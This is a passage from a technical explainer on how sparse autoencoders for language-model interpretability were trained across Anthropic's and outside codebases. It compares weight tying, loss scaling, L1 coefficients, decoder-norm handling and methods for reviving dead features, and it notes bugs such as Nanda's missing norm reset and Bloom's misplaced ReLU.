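A feature that fires once in a million tokens has about a 37% chance of being absent from a million stored activations, and practically no chance of being absent from 20 million. Training repeatedly on the same activations cannot supply a missing feature. The real risk is higher because tokens from the same text are not independent.

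Koriagin and colleagues measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. With 16,000 features and 128 million training tokens, it was 0.580 when they repeated a million activations 128 times, and 0.639 when every activation was new. Repeating eight million activations 16 times came within 0.005 of the best score. With 1.28 billion training tokens, 20 million distinct activations were enough for 16,000 features, but 128,000 features needed 160 million. Storing 20 million activations instead of 1.28 billion cut storage from 9.54 TiB to 153 GiB.

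They summarised the value of repetition in a formula for the number of fresh activations that a repeated store is worth:

N_eff = U [1 + R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of different activations, R is the number of extra times the SAE trains on each one, and R* determines how quickly repeats become less useful. In the simpler of two fits, R* is 13.7. Training 64 times on 20 million activations, or 1.28 billion in total, is then equivalent to training once on about 290 million different ones. This makes little difference for the small dictionary, because extra data adds little by that stage. In the second fit, which matched the results better, R* is smaller for larger dictionaries, so they gain less from each repeat.

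Some scores other than reconstruction behaved differently. Automated interpretability scores came close to their best only with stores two to four times larger than the researchers recommended, although the differences were small. For the two larger dictionaries they tested, feature absorption, in which one feature takes over part of another's role, got worse as variety increased. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the small differences may be noise.

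The study mostly used BatchTopK SAEs, with an extra loss term for dead features. Anthropic's 2023 SAEs used an L1 penalty and no such term, so its warning about repeated data may still have been right for the recipe that the early scripts copied. The study also did not vary how well the activations were shuffled, and the 2023 disagreement over shuffling has not been tested at a comparable scale.

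## Which choices about weights and loss were copied, changed or miscopied?

The outside codebases copied Anthropic's untied weights and decoder bias fairly faithfully. They were less faithful on the length of the decoder vectors, where Nanda left out a step, and on the scale of the loss, which each codebase handled differently. As a result, an L1 coefficient from one of the early write-ups means little in another codebase. Anthropic's revised recipe of April 2024 removed most of these problems.

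### Tied or untied weights

Cunningham's group tied the weights, making the encoder the transpose of the decoder, which roughly halves the number of parameters to learn. Anthropic learned the encoder and decoder separately, and Nanda, Marks and Mueller, and Bloom all followed Anthropic.

Anthropic kept the encoder and decoder weights separate to help the SAE distinguish similar features. Bricken and colleagues describe three features in their one-layer model that respond to different kinds of text in base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. The three decoder vectors are similar. The encoder vectors are also similar, but less so, which helps the SAE tell the three kinds of text apart.

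A small example shows why the tilt helps. Suppose two features have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (1, 0), so only the first feature is present. With tied weights and no biases, the feature values are 1 and 0.8, so the second feature fires when it should be 0. An encoder bias of −0.8 would bring the second value to 0, but would also cut it from 1 to 0.2 when that feature is present. If the encoder vectors are instead (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), the values are 1 and 0, which is correct. Each encoder vector then has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with its own decoder vector.

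In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda makes the same argument by distinguishing the direction that represents a feature from the direction that detects it. The two coincide only if all the decoder vectors are at right angles, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. Outside the ultra-low-frequency cluster, he measured a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, with a smaller group of features around 0.75. Random vectors of that dimension would score close to zero, so the two are clearly related but not equal.

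This shows that an SAE with untied weights learns different encoder and decoder weights, but not that the resulting features are better, since Nanda trained no tied SAE for comparison. Anthropic's appendix doesn't settle the question either, because Bricken and colleagues say they offer intuition and anecdotal evidence for their changes rather than rigorous ablations. Cunningham's group came closest to a direct test and found that untying the weights kept more features active on MLP activations.

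### The decoder bias

Bricken and colleagues added a decoder bias to their SAE because, without one, it failed to reproduce their earlier results on toy problems. They initialized the bias to the geometric median of the activations.

A few extreme activations move the geometric median much less than they move the mean. For the numbers 0, 1, 1, 2 and 96, the geometric median is the ordinary median, 1, while the mean is 20. Poor initialization can leave many features dead, as happened with AlphaFold3.

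Marks and Mueller's SAEs and Bloom's had the same shared bias. Bloom found that the decoder biases some of his SAEs had learned were fairly close to the geometric median of about 250,000 random activations, and closer to it than to the mean. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, he credits starting the bias at the geometric median with helping him avoid features that fire on a large share of tokens, which had made his earlier SAEs look better than they were. But he also thought that starting at the mean was possibly just as good, so the benefit may come from starting near the centre of the data rather than from the median itself.

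### Why decoder vectors had to have length 1

The L1 penalty applies to the feature values and not to the decoder vectors. Training can therefore lower the penalty without making the SAE any sparser. For any number c, it can make the following changes:

W_d → cW_d, W_e → W_e/c, b_e → b_e/c

Every feature value is now c times smaller and every decoder vector c times longer, so the reconstruction is the same but the penalty is c times smaller. In the two-number example, c = 10 shrinks the feature values from 1.8 and 0.8 to 0.18 and 0.08, and the loss falls from 0.34 to 0.106. With c = 100, the loss is 0.083, nearly all of it reconstruction error. Both features are still active, but the penalty now has almost no influence on training.

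Anthropic prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder vector at 1. Sam Stevens points out in his notes on training SAEs that the constraint also makes feature values comparable, since a feature with a much shorter decoder vector would need a much larger value to contribute the same amount.

The simplest way to keep decoder vectors at unit length is to divide each one by its length after every training step. Bricken and colleagues did this at first, but it works badly with the Adam optimiser. Adam bases its steps on running averages of past gradients, which include the component that changes the vector's length, even though the reset undoes that change. The solution is to remove that component from the gradient before Adam receives it.

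To see which part to remove, take a decoder vector d of length 1 and add a small change δ:

‖d + δ‖² = 1 + 2(d · δ) + ‖δ‖²

For a small change, the last term is negligible, so the length stays the same if d · δ = 0. The gradient g therefore has to lose its component along d:

g′ = g − (g · d)d

Since d · d = 1, the product d · g′ is g · d − g · d = 0, as required. If d = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, 0), then g · d = 0.6 and g′ = (0.64, −0.48).

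### Nanda's missing reset

Bricken and colleagues report that removing the parallel gradient gave a small but real reduction in the total loss. They say they did this "instead" of their first, naive approach, the reset, so a reader could easily conclude that the projection replaces the reset.

The projection keeps the vector's length at 1 only for infinitely small steps. A step at right angles to a vector always makes it slightly longer, and the increases accumulate over hundreds of thousands of steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, deliberately large to make the effect visible, plain gradient descent moves the vector above to (0.536, 0.848), whose length is 1.003. Adam makes the drift worse because it rescales each coordinate separately, which changes the direction of the step. Its first step would be about 0.1 in both coordinates, which takes the vector to (0.5, 0.9), with a length of 1.03.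 AI Safety Foundation's *Linear layer with unit norm weights*, part of the documentation for the sparse_autoencoder package, gives Adam's behaviour as the reason for normalising after every step.

Nanda had removed the gradients parallel to the decoder vectors but had not reset the vectors' lengths to 1. He did not say whether Anthropic's wording had misled him. The lengths carried "some real signal", not just random drift. A feature whose decoder vector has length 1.25 incurs 20% less L1 penalty than it would at length 1 for the same contribution, so the L1 coefficient was effectively different for each feature.

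The bug was probably much milder than having no constraint at all. The L1 penalty makes feature values too small, so the reconstruction error pushes the decoder vectors to grow to compensate. Nanda's projection removed most of that push. The bug also didn't directly affect his encoder–decoder similarities or his figures for how many neurons each feature involves, because neither depends on a vector's length. The lengths could still have affected them indirectly by changing which features the SAE learned.

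### What happens when every activation doubles

Activations differ greatly in size between models, and between layers of the same model, so it matters how the loss responds to their scale. If every activation doubles, an SAE can adjust by doubling its biases without changing its weights. Its feature values and reconstruction error then double too.

With the plain loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, doubling the scale of the activations makes the reconstruction term four times as large but the L1 term only twice as large, so λ has to double to restore the balance.

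Marks wanted a loss without this problem, and in February 2024 he described the one in dictionary_learning:

L = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ‖f‖₁

The error is no longer squared, so both terms of the loss double. This doesn't change which SAE is best. Marks noted only that the learning rate might need adjusting.

Bloom's loss is harder to establish. Marks said that Bloom divided the squared error by the variance of the activations. Both quantities grow with the square of the activations' scale, so doubling the activations would leave the reconstruction term unchanged but double the L1 term. Marks thought this was a poor choice because layers with larger activations would get a heavier penalty.

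Another commenter on the same post quoted a line of Bloom's code and asked why it contained a square root:

1 / (x_centred**2).sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True).sqrt()

The square root makes the code divide by the length of the centred activation rather than by its squared length, which behaves like the variance. When the activations double, the squared error quadruples and the divisor doubles, so the reconstruction term doubles, as the L1 term does. The commenter suspected a mistake, but the square root gives the loss the property that Marks wanted. Nobody answered the question in that thread, so it isn't clear whether Bloom intended this.

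| Loss | Reconstruction term | L1 term | Change in λ that restores the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain squared error | ×4 | ×2 | Double it |
| dictionary_learning's square root | ×2 | ×2 | None |
| Bloom's, as Marks described it | ×1 | ×2 | Halve it |
| Bloom's, according to the quoted line | ×2 | ×2 | None |

Bloom gives another account in his own post, where he credits Georg Lang with pointing out that the reconstruction loss grows quadratically with the size of the activations and the L1 term only linearly. Activations are larger in later layers, and Bloom had used the same coefficient throughout, so he concluded that he had penalised later layers too little. The plain loss does behave this way. The post and its comments therefore imply conflicting answers about whether Bloom's penalty became weaker, became stronger or stayed the same in later layers.

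The results don't show whether Lang's explanation is correct. L0 mostly rose with depth, as it would if the explanation were correct, but Bloom expected more features to fire in later layers anyway. A weaker penalty should also have improved reconstruction, but the variance explained fell from 99% in layer 0 to 92% in layer 9. If the quoted line is accurate, Lang's explanation doesn't apply.

Inconsistent loss across layers was a common problem. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a LessWrong post, describes it as a flaw in the original SAE design and proposes a normalisation to correct it.

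### Why 0.003, 0.001 and 0.00008 can't be compared

Marks also noticed that he and Bloom had both averaged the squared error over the numbers in an activation, where the usual definition adds them up. Their reported errors were therefore too low by a factor of 512 for Marks and 768 for Bloom, and he called them "deceptively low". Anthropic had averaged too, and with a squared error, averaging over n numbers multiplies the effective L1 coefficient by n. (Conjecture's division by dictionary size had distorted the L1 term in a similar way.)

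The early write-ups give these coefficients:

| | L1 coefficient | Numbers per activation | Reconstruction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | 0.003 | 2,048 | Not spelled out in his post |
| Marks and Mueller | 0.001 and 0.003 | 512 | Square root of the error |
| Bloom | 0.00008 | 768 | Averaged squared error, divided by the activation's length |

For activations of length 100, Bloom's coefficient of 0.00008 is equivalent to about 6 in the plain loss. Multiplying it by 768 gives 0.061, and undoing the division by length multiplies that by 100. If Bloom had divided by the squared length instead, the equivalent would be about 600. Nanda's 0.003 is equivalent to either 0.003 or about 6, depending on whether his code summed or averaged.

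The square-root form has no fixed conversion at all. The gradient of ‖x − x̂‖ is the gradient of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by 2‖x − x̂‖, so a coefficient of λ in the square-root form acts like

2‖x − x̂‖λ

in the plain loss. If the error has length 3, a coefficient of 0.003 acts like 0.018. As the reconstruction improves, the equivalent coefficient falls. If the code averages before taking the root, it has to be multiplied by √512, or about 23, as well.

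The square-root form also puts an upper limit of 1 on useful values of λ. Each decoder vector has length 1, so increasing a feature's value by 1 moves the reconstruction by a distance of 1. This reduces the error by at most 1 and raises the penalty by λ. If λ is above 1, using any feature increases the loss, and the best SAE is one in which every feature is dead. The plain loss has no such limit, because increasing a feature's value by 1 can reduce a large squared error by far more than 1.

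Nanda and Marks both used a sparsity coefficient of 0.003, which worked for Nanda but left most of Marks's features dead. Their models and activations differed as well as their losses, so the loss isn't the only possible explanation, but there was no good reason to expect the same coefficient to work in both setups. Someone moving between codebases would do better to choose a target L0 and search for the coefficient that produces it.

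### Anthropic's April 2024 recipe

Anthropic published a new training recipe in April 2024. Its loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

where d_i is the decoder vector of feature i. The penalty now multiplies each feature's value by the length of its decoder vector. If training makes a decoder vector ten times longer and the feature's value ten times smaller, the product stays the same and there is nothing to gain. The decoder vectors can therefore have any length, and the code needs neither the gradient projection nor the reset that Nanda missed. Tom Conerly and his co-authors at Anthropic believed that this was the most important change they had made since *Towards Monosemanticity*.

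After training, they convert the SAE into an equivalent one with decoder vectors of length 1. They divide each decoder vector by its length and multiply the matching encoder vector and bias by that length, which makes feature values comparable again.

The recipe changed most of the other choices too:

- The encoder no longer subtracts the decoder bias, which the SAE now only adds at the end.
- Both biases start at zero, so nobody has to compute a geometric median.
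- The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, and the two are then free to diverge.
- The decoder vectors start in random directions, all with the same length, usually about 0.1. The authors admit that they chose this length "in an unprincipled way".
- The L1 coefficient rises from zero to its final value over the first 5% of training.

Dropping the subtraction doesn't limit what the SAE can do in principle, since Huben had shown that an encoder bias can do the same job. It also removes the constant input that Anthropic had blamed two months earlier for the shared direction in the ultra-low-frequency cluster, although the update doesn't give this as a reason.

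The recipe handles scale by changing the data instead of the loss. It multiplies all the activations by one constant, chosen so that their average length is √n. If the average length is 100 and n is 768, the constant is 27.7/100, or 0.277. If every activation doubles, the constant halves, and the SAE receives the same input. This was intended to make the same λ mean the same thing across models of different sizes, and the suggested default was 5.

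This time they almost certainly summed the squared error, as the formula shows. In one of their runs, the L1 norm was 11.6 with λ = 5, so the penalty was 58. After the rescaling, an SAE that reconstructed nothing would have a mean squared error of around 1. If they had averaged the error, training would have turned every feature off.

Bloom's coefficient can be converted to Anthropic's scale. In the plain loss, λ = 5 on rescaled activations is equivalent to 5s/√n on the originals, where s is the average length of the originals. Bloom's 0.00008 is equivalent to about 0.00008ns. Dividing this by s/√n cancels s and gives 0.00008 × 768 × √768, or about 1.7. The two coefficients therefore differ by a factor of more than 60,000 as written, but only by a factor of about three in effect. This conversion relies on the line of code that the commenter quoted, and on the centred activations being about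 as long as the originals. If the centred activations are much shorter, Bloom's penalty was even weaker.

Even on Anthropic's scale, the same coefficient doesn't produce the same sparsity. The update reports these values of L0 for SAEs with 131,072 features:

| Activations | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 100 | 39 | 20 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264 | 70 | 26 |
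| Four-layer model, residual stream | 82 | 33 | 9 |

L0 can also vary for less obvious reasons. Anthropic's researchers had seen cases where training for twice as long with half as many features changed the squared error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%. They therefore judged changes to the recipe by the loss, and were generally pleased with anything that consistently lowered it by at least 1%, though they acknowledged that a low loss isn't the ultimate goal of an SAE. The new recipe is better supported than the old one, but they tested its choices mostly together rather than separately.

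### How the two libraries took it in

By version 6, SAELens had made most of the new recipe compulsory. According to its migration guide, training always multiplies the L1 penalty by the length of the decoder vector, which the developers call "always the right thing to do". SAELens also always initializes the decoder as Anthropic described in April 2024. The example configuration uses Anthropic's default L1 coefficient of 5 and learning rate of 0.00005, and rescales the activations by their average size. Decode Research's training documentation also lists a setting for gradually raising the L1 coefficient.

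But the example also subtracts the decoder bias from the input, as the 2023 recipe does, so an SAE trained with these settings matches neither of Anthropic's published designs exactly. It can represent everything that the April design can, but its weights may change differently during training.

dictionary_learning adopted at least the rescaling, as an option. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), whose *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* applies SAEs to models that process images, include a copy of the library with their code. Its evaluation script can rescale activations to an average length of √n, and it undoes the rescaling before putting the reconstruction back into the model. It calculates the constant afresh for each batch, however, whereas Anthropic used one constant for the whole dataset. The script still reports the unsquared error that Marks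 had preferred, now without the averaging over dimensions that he had called a mistake.

Anyone moving settings between the two libraries needs to check which loss the trainer uses, because Anthropic's default coefficient of 5 would kill every feature under the square-root loss that Marks described.

Anthropic has since moved away from the L1 penalty but kept the correction for length. A loss published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in January 2025 multiplies each feature's value by the length of its decoder vector, then applies a tanh function, which levels off for large values.

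## How did each codebase deal with features that stop firing?

Features died during training in all the early codebases. Anthropic and most outside replicators gave dead features new weights partway through the run, but they differed in which features they reset and when. Bloom switched to ghost gradients, an extra loss term meant to revive dead features, but his code computed it incorrectly. Newer recipes from Anthropic and OpenAI rely more on initial weights that keep features alive.

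### Why a dead feature cannot recover

Take a feature j with encoder vector w_j, bias b_j and decoder vector d_j. Before the ReLU, its value on an activation x is

a_j = w_j · (x − b_d) + b_j

If a_j is positive, the feature fires, and the plain loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ has these gradients:

- for the bias, λ − 2 d_j · (x − x̂)
- for the encoder vector, the same number times (x − b_d)
- for the decoder vector, −2 a_j (x − x̂)

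If a_j is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, and its output stays at zero after a small change to the weights, so all three gradients are zero. A dead feature has a negative a_j on every token, so training never changes its weights. Only a shift in the decoder bias, which all the features share, could make it fire again.

The bias gradient also shows how a feature dies. In the earlier worked example, the reconstruction missed the activation by (0.2, 0.2) and λ was 0.1. Suppose the third feature, with decoder vector (−0.6, −0.8), had fired very weakly on that token. Its bias gradient would have been 0.1 + 2 × 0.28 = 0.66, so training would have lowered the bias. A feature whose decoder vector never points towards the error has its bias lowered in this way whenever it fires, until it stops firing. Bricken and colleagues found that more features died when the learning rate was too high, the batches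 were too small or training ran for too long.

### Anthropic's resampling procedure

Anthropic reset dead features at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a run of a million steps. Each reset worked as follows:

1. Find the features that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activations.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random activations.
3. Give each of these activations a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
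4. For each dead feature, draw one activation with these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and make it the decoder vector.
5. Point the encoder vector in the same direction, with a fifth of the average length of the live features' encoder vectors, and set the bias to zero.
6. Clear the Adam optimiser's running averages for every weight and bias that changed.

Squaring the loss makes the activations that the SAE reconstructs worst more likely to be chosen. If three activations have losses of 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities of being chosen are 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14. The short encoder vector keeps the new feature's value small. If live encoder vectors have an average length of 1 and the chosen activation has length 10 after subtracting the decoder bias, the new feature's value on it is at most 2, while reconstructing the activation would require a value of about 10. Bricken and colleagues considered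 this small value crucial for not disturbing the rest of the SAE.

The procedure did better than either no resampling or random new weights. It still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

It also missed features that were nearly dead. A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens fires about ten times in 102 million, so the check in step 1 counts it as alive. One of Anthropic's runs had a cluster of uninterpretable features that fired at about that rate. The number of dead features therefore understated how much of the dictionary was useless.

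### What the copies changed

| | Anthropic | Nanda | Marks and Mueller | Conmy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features reset | No firing in 12,500 steps | Firing on fewer than 1 token in 100,000 | Anthropic's scheme | Close to Anthropic's scheme |
| Steps with a reset | 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 | About every 29,000 | 30,000, 60,000 and 90,000 | 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 |
| Length of run | 1 million steps | About 490,000 steps | 100,000 steps | Mostly about 60,000 steps |
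| New weights | Based on badly reconstructed activations | Random | Based on badly reconstructed activations | Based on badly reconstructed activations |

Nanda's stricter rule caught features that were nearly dead. He explains in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* that he had few truly dead features and that the very rare ones seemed uninterpretable. But he acknowledges that the rule would also stop his SAE from learning any feature that was meant to be that rare. In the Anthropic run with the cluster of nearly dead features, the interpretable features had a peak at a firing rate of about one token in 100,000, which was Nanda's cut-off. His rule would have reset a good share of that SAE's useful features along with the useless ones.

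Marks and Mueller copied Anthropic's reset procedure but changed its timing. Anthropic did its last reset a tenth of the way through training, which left 900,000 steps, or about 7.4 billion activations, to train the new features. In *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, the last reset came at step 90,000 of 100,000, which left about 80 million activations. Marks and Mueller noticed that reset features tended to fire very often at first. With a bias of zero, a new feature fires on any activation that points even slightly in the direction of its encoder vector, which can be a large share of all tokens. They suspected, "with very low confidence", that 10,000 steps were too few for these features to become rare, which would explain the very frequent features in their smaller dictionaries.

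Resets didn't prevent dead features in their larger dictionaries either. The reset at step 90,000 should have restarted every dead feature, but 77% to 88% of features were not alive at the end. Most of the restarted features must have died again within 10,000 steps or fired too rarely to show up in the check. This fits Marks's view that the L1 coefficient was too high, since a new direction doesn't help a feature for long if the penalty outweighs what the feature contributes.

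### Learning-rate warm-up and Conmy's ranking

Marks and Mueller had raised the learning rate gradually to stop Adam from killing features in the first few steps. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by an estimate of the gradient's usual size. On the first step both come from a single batch, so they nearly cancel and every weight moves by about the full learning rate, even if its gradient is tiny. A few steps of that size can push a feature's pre-activation below zero on every token.

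Conmy arrived at the same idea independently and described it in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, posted on 21 December 2023. He raised the learning rate from a tenth of its normal value to the full rate over 1,000 steps, both at the start of training and after every resampling. Repeating the warm-up makes sense because resampling clears Adam's averages for the new weights, which recreates the conditions at the start of training. Marks then added the repeated warm-up to dictionary_learning.

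Conmy ranked five parts of the recipe by how much they improved the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered on gelu-1l, the one-layer model that Nanda had used:

1. **Width.** Wider SAEs mattered most.
2. **Resampling.** In almost all runs, loss recovered rose sharply at the resets. L0 jumped too, but soon fell back to slightly above its earlier level.
3. **Learning-rate warm-up, at the start and after each reset.** This gave a reasonable gain in loss recovered at widths of 65,000 and 131,000 features.
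4. **Learning rate.** Lower rates led to a higher L0 without recovering more loss, so he used 0.0012.
5. **Shuffling.** He put this last because of his unshuffled runs.

Conmy also compared Anthropic's resampling with random new weights, using several SAEs with 131,000 features each. Random weights reduced L0 slightly but reduced loss recovered a lot. Leaving out the warm-up did less harm than leaving out Anthropic's way of choosing the new weights. This is the closest thing to a direct test of Nanda's shortcut, because both used the same language model, although Conmy's SAEs were eight times wider. The result makes it more plausible that random resets caused Nanda's large cluster of rare features, as Nanda suspected, but Conmy measured neither the cluster nor the features' interpretability.

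The fourth item is the weakest. Bricken and colleagues had found that lower learning rates gave lower loss and more real features if training ran for long enough. Most of Conmy's runs stopped after about 245 million activations, compared with Anthropic's 8 billion, and he had cut the low-rate runs short. He said he wasn't sure of the result. One reader replied that advice with detailed results and code was about ten times more useful than the usual way of reporting such insights.

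### Ghost gradients

Resampling happens a few times per run and disrupts training each time. In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton at Anthropic proposed a gentler method that acts at every step. It gives dead features a gradient that trains them to reconstruct what the live features miss.

Write r for the error x − x̂, and D for the set of features that have not fired for 2 million tokens. The code runs the SAE a second time with only the features in D, and replaces the ReLU with an exponential:

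g = Σ_{j∈D} exp(a_j) d_j

It then adds this term to the loss:

L_ghost = c ‖r − s g‖², with s = ‖r‖ / (2‖g‖) and c = ‖r‖² / ‖r − s g‖²

The factor s scales the dead features' output to half the length of the error, and c scales the whole term to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss. The code must treat both factors as constants when it computes gradients. Anthropic describes s as a constant, but only the numerator of c. If the denominator were not also held constant, it would cancel the quantity that c multiplies, and the term would have no gradient.

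The exponential gives dead features a nonzero gradient. For a dead feature with a_j = −2, the ReLU's output and gradient are both 0, while the exponential's are both 0.135. If the feature's decoder vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the error is (0.2, 0.2), with length 0.283, then after scaling the feature's output has length 0.141 and points in almost the same direction as the error. A larger a_j would bring the output closer to the error, so training raises a_j until the feature fires again.

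The gradient can lower a_j on some tokens. With a single dead feature, it raises a_j only if the cosine similarity between the decoder vector and the error is above 0.5. Otherwise it lowers a_j while turning the decoder vector towards the error.

Jermyn and Templeton reported that SAEs trained with ghost gradients had very few dead features, often none, and did at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live features. The method's second pass roughly doubles the compute needed for training. They argued that this was often worthwhile, since more than half the features in a very large SAE could die even with resampling. A resampled SAE with 100,000 features, half of them dead, takes about as much compute to train as a 50,000-feature SAE with ghost gradients. If more than half die, ghost gradients take less compute.

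Anthropic soon became less confident in ghost gradients. In February, Tom Conerly wrote that a bug had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, so the extra loss term had applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients were still a big improvement on one-layer models, but initial experiments on larger models showed little difference, and Conerly didn't think the team understood well when or why they helped. By March, Anthropic had made other changes and bug fixes, and several of its earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference. Researchers at Google DeepMind replicated ghost gradients and found that they did worse than resampling.

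### Bloom's misplaced ReLU

Bloom learned of ghost gradients from the January update and added them to his code within about a week. Before that, he had trained SAEs with about 50,000 features on 1 billion tokens, resampling three times. This took 20 hours and might cost about $10 on a rented graphics card. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports that with ghost gradients, he got similar variance explained, L0 and loss recovered in three hours, using 25,000 features and 300 million tokens. He no longer had to wait for the loss to settle after resampling, which he said made the loss curves "go a bit nuts". He also reasoned that he could start with fewer features if few of them died.

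The morning after he published the post, he added a correction, because a reader had found a mistake in the code. It computed

exp(ReLU(a_j)) instead of exp(a_j)

For a dead feature with a_j = −2, the ReLU gives 0 and the exponential of 0 is 1. The result is 1 for every negative a_j, so its gradient is zero, and the encoder vector and bias get no gradient that could make the feature fire again. The decoder vector still gets a gradient because the feature's output is not zero. Bloom's code therefore trained dead features to point towards the error without giving them any way to become active.

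Yet almost every feature in Bloom's later layers was alive. He ran ablations and concluded that this was partly because he had halved the size of the dictionary. He had done so just after adding ghost gradients, which made the method appear to work. He found that a correct version of ghost gradients did reduce the number of dead features further. He edited the summary, but a later passage still attributes the low number of dead features to ghost gradients.

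The shorter training time does not show that ghost gradients worked. The compute needed to train an SAE grows roughly with the number of features times the number of tokens. Bloom cut the features by a factor of 2 and the tokens by 3.3, which is about 6.7 times less work and accounts for the drop from 20 hours to 3. The smaller run was good enough, but ghost gradients may not be the reason, because Bloom had also stopped resampling and initialized the decoder bias at the geometric median. Training the smaller SAE once without the ghost term would have produced about the same number of dead features and exposed the bug before publication.

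Because the training code was public, someone outside the project could find the error within a day. With only a written description that mentioned "ghost gradients", readers would have had to assume that they worked.

### Keeping features alive from the start

In April 2024, Anthropic stopped using resampling and ghost gradients. With its new recipe, fewer than 1% of features were dead (had not fired in 10 million tokens) at the end of training, and neither method lowered the loss any further. Anthropic left open whether resetting features that were alive but of little value might help.

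Two of the recipe's changes should keep features alive. One is initializing each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector. Early in training, the reconstruction is close to zero, so the error is nearly equal to the activation. When a feature fires because the activation lies along its encoder vector, its decoder vector also points towards the error, so its contribution reduces the error. If the two vectors were random and unrelated, the contribution would increase the error about half the time.

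The other is the gradual increase of the L1 coefficient λ. At the start, λ is zero in the bias gradient λ − 2 d_j · (x − x̂), so training pushes every feature that reduces reconstruction error, even slightly, to fire more. The penalty takes effect only after features have had time to find a direction.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers independently arrived at the same starting weights, but they still needed a term to revive dead features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that up to 90% of features in their TopK SAEs died without countermeasures. These SAEs have no L1 penalty, so the penalty that Anthropic had blamed for killing features cannot be the whole cause. A feature in a TopK SAE also stops learning if other features always have larger values.

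Their remedy adds an auxiliary loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖r − r̂‖²

Here r is again the error, α sets the weight of the extra term, and r̂ is a reconstruction of the error that uses only the dead features with the highest values on that token. A dead feature can therefore get a gradient even when live features have higher values. The extra term has the same purpose as ghost gradients, but it has no exponential and uses only the top dead features.

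With this loss and the matching starting weights, 7% of the features, or over a million, died in an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4 activations. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite Anthropic's SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive. Anthropic's April recipe had worked without trouble up to several million features, and Anthropic had warned that the starting weights might cause problems in larger SAEs.

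### Anthropic's January 2025 notes

Anthropic published another recipe in January 2025, as a starting point for outside groups. Hoagy Cunningham, who worked on the first open replications, co-wrote it. The recipe trains JumpReLU SAEs, where θ_j is the threshold of feature j, and includes three measures against dead features.

It uses a sample of the data to set each feature's starting bias so that the feature fires on a fraction 10,000/m of tokens, where m is the number of features. About 10,000 features are therefore active on each token at the start, far more than in a finished SAE. The sparsity penalty then rises from zero throughout training instead of over the first 5%, which gradually reduces the number of active features.

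The third defence is what Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, a small penalty on features that do not fire. The notes print it as

L_P = λ_P Σ_j ReLU(θ_j − f_j) ‖d_j‖

But f_j is the feature's value after the threshold, which is zero whenever the feature is inactive. With a threshold of 1 and a decoder vector of length 1, the printed term is λ_P for any inactive feature, whether its value before the threshold is 0.9 or −2. The encoder of a feature far below its threshold would therefore get no gradient, which is the same failure as in Bloom's code. The name of the loss, and the statement that it gives a gradient whenever a feature is inactive, imply that the intended variable was a_j, the value before the threshold. The term is then 3λ_P for a feature at −2, and it falls by λ_P for each unit increase in a_j.

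Unlike ghost gradients and OpenAI's auxiliary loss, the pre-act loss ignores what the SAE fails to reconstruct. It pushes every inactive feature upwards on every token. Nearly all features are inactive at any moment, so the loss needs a tiny weight. Anthropic uses λ_P = 0.000003, compared with a sparsity coefficient of 10 to 20. Anthropic found the loss extremely helpful but had not tested all its choices separately.

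An earlier version of Anthropic's notes also mistakenly gave the range of the starting decoder weights as ±1/n instead of ±1/√n, where n is the size of an activation. Anyone who copied this for GPT-2 Small, where n = 768, would have started with decoder vectors about 28 times too short. Anthropic has corrected the page.

None of these methods has eliminated dead features on every model. On some models, over 70% of features die even with OpenAI's auxiliary loss. Anthropic's rule for the starting bias should help where a large constant offset in the activations causes the problem, as with AlphaFold3, because it sets each feature's bias so that the feature fires at the chosen rate, whatever the offset.

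### What the libraries do now

Both libraries use different methods for different SAEs. SAELens dropped ghost gradients in version 6, and its standard SAEs now rely on Anthropic's April 2024 initialization method to keep features alive, with the option of gradually increasing the L1 coefficient.

dictionary_learning has accumulated methods instead: Anthropic's resampling in the original code, ghost gradients from an outside contributor, and an auxiliary loss in the TopK trainer.

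## Why did two codebases score the same autoencoders differently?

Bloom and Marks tested the same SAEs on texts of different lengths. Bloom trained his GPT-2 Small SAEs on 128-token texts, and they scored well on texts of that length. Marks used dictionary_learning to score two of them on longer texts, and they scored badly. Finding this out took a long exchange of comments under *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, partly because the two codebases' results also differed on several other numbers for unrelated reasons.

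### The two sets of scores

Marks chose layers 1 and 7 pseudo-randomly. He ran his evaluation once, then again on OpenWebText, the text Bloom had trained on.

| | Bloom | Marks, first run | Marks, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: loss with reconstruction | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| Layer 1: L0 | 14.7 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Layer 1: variance explained | 98.4% | 92% | 95% |
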